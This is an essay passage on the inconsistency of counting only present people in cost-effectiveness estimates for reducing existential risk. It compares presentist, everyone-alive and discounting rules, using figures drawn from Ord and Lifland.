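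One commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper switches groups more quickly. The commenter favours actions that benefit "the billions of people alive today, or people who will soon exist", but then argues against a pause in AI development because it would harm "billions of currently living people" who would wait longer for new medicines. This argument leaves out the people who will soon exist, although they complicate the case. If an early launch goes badly, most of them will never exist, so they aren't people who "will" soon exist. Another commenter replied that an argument on behalf of everyone alive and the next generation would look very different from Bostrom's.

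### How serious is the inconsistency?

Changing rules often has little effect on the numbers. Over the next ten years, today's population is within about 5% of the right average under either the presentist or the everyone-alive rule. Over twenty years, the two rules give costs of $390 and $335 in the example above. For someone who expects a catastrophe soon, other uncertainties matter more than the population figure. Lifland's other inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and one commenter on his post guessed that after the first billion dollars or so, further spending on existential risk achieves 10 to 100 times less per dollar.

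This defence only works if the risk figure is short-term too. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, about 2% falls in the next twenty years, and a presentist who ignores everything later would pay $1,950 per life instead of $390. An author who thinks nearly all the risk falls in the next twenty years can avoid this, but needs an estimate for those years. Taking the population from a short period and the probability from a long one makes the work look more cost-effective than using either period for both.

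Authors can also reply that they were never presentists. Near-termism might limit the period that counts rather than the people, so that anyone who suffers in the coming decades counts, whenever they were born. Lifland draws a similar distinction within longtermism. Longtermists usually want to influence events in the next few decades because of their long-term effects, although the word suggests attempts to influence events in the distant future. If near-termists care about the coming decades, the everyone-alive toll is the natural one for them, and they have not changed rules.

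Limiting the dates of events doesn't exclude later generations. An extinction in 2035 is a near-term event, but it would also prevent a girl from being born in 2060. A cut-off date for effects doesn't solve this problem, just as it didn't for the actualist. The near-termist still needs a rule about which people count, such as counting everyone who is killed and nobody who is never born.

Discounting the future doesn't supply that rule either. One forum commenter suggested that the usual alternative to longtermism is some positive discount rate, not complete indifference to future people. At 3% a year, 130 million births a year continuing forever are equivalent to 130 million / 0.03 = 4.3 billion births today. On the total view, an extinction this year would then cause 8.3 billion deaths and the loss of the equivalent of another 4.3 billion lives. Discounting reduces how much later generations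 count, but they still make up about a third of the total.

The inconsistency matters most when an author uses the argument to persuade people who reject longtermism. *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, one of the essays Lifland was answering, recommends talking about the danger to people alive now. Its author replied that, to the extent he was a long-termist, it was because he thought extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that the essay didn't say this, and that it seemed not fully honest to persuade people to work on existential risk without telling them.

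Including children born before the catastrophe is a much smaller addition than that, and most readers would probably accept it if asked. An author could write that the estimate includes everyone the catastrophe would kill, even those not yet born, but gives no weight to people who would never be born. A reader who had agreed that only the living matter could then see that the estimate also counts some people who aren't yet alive.
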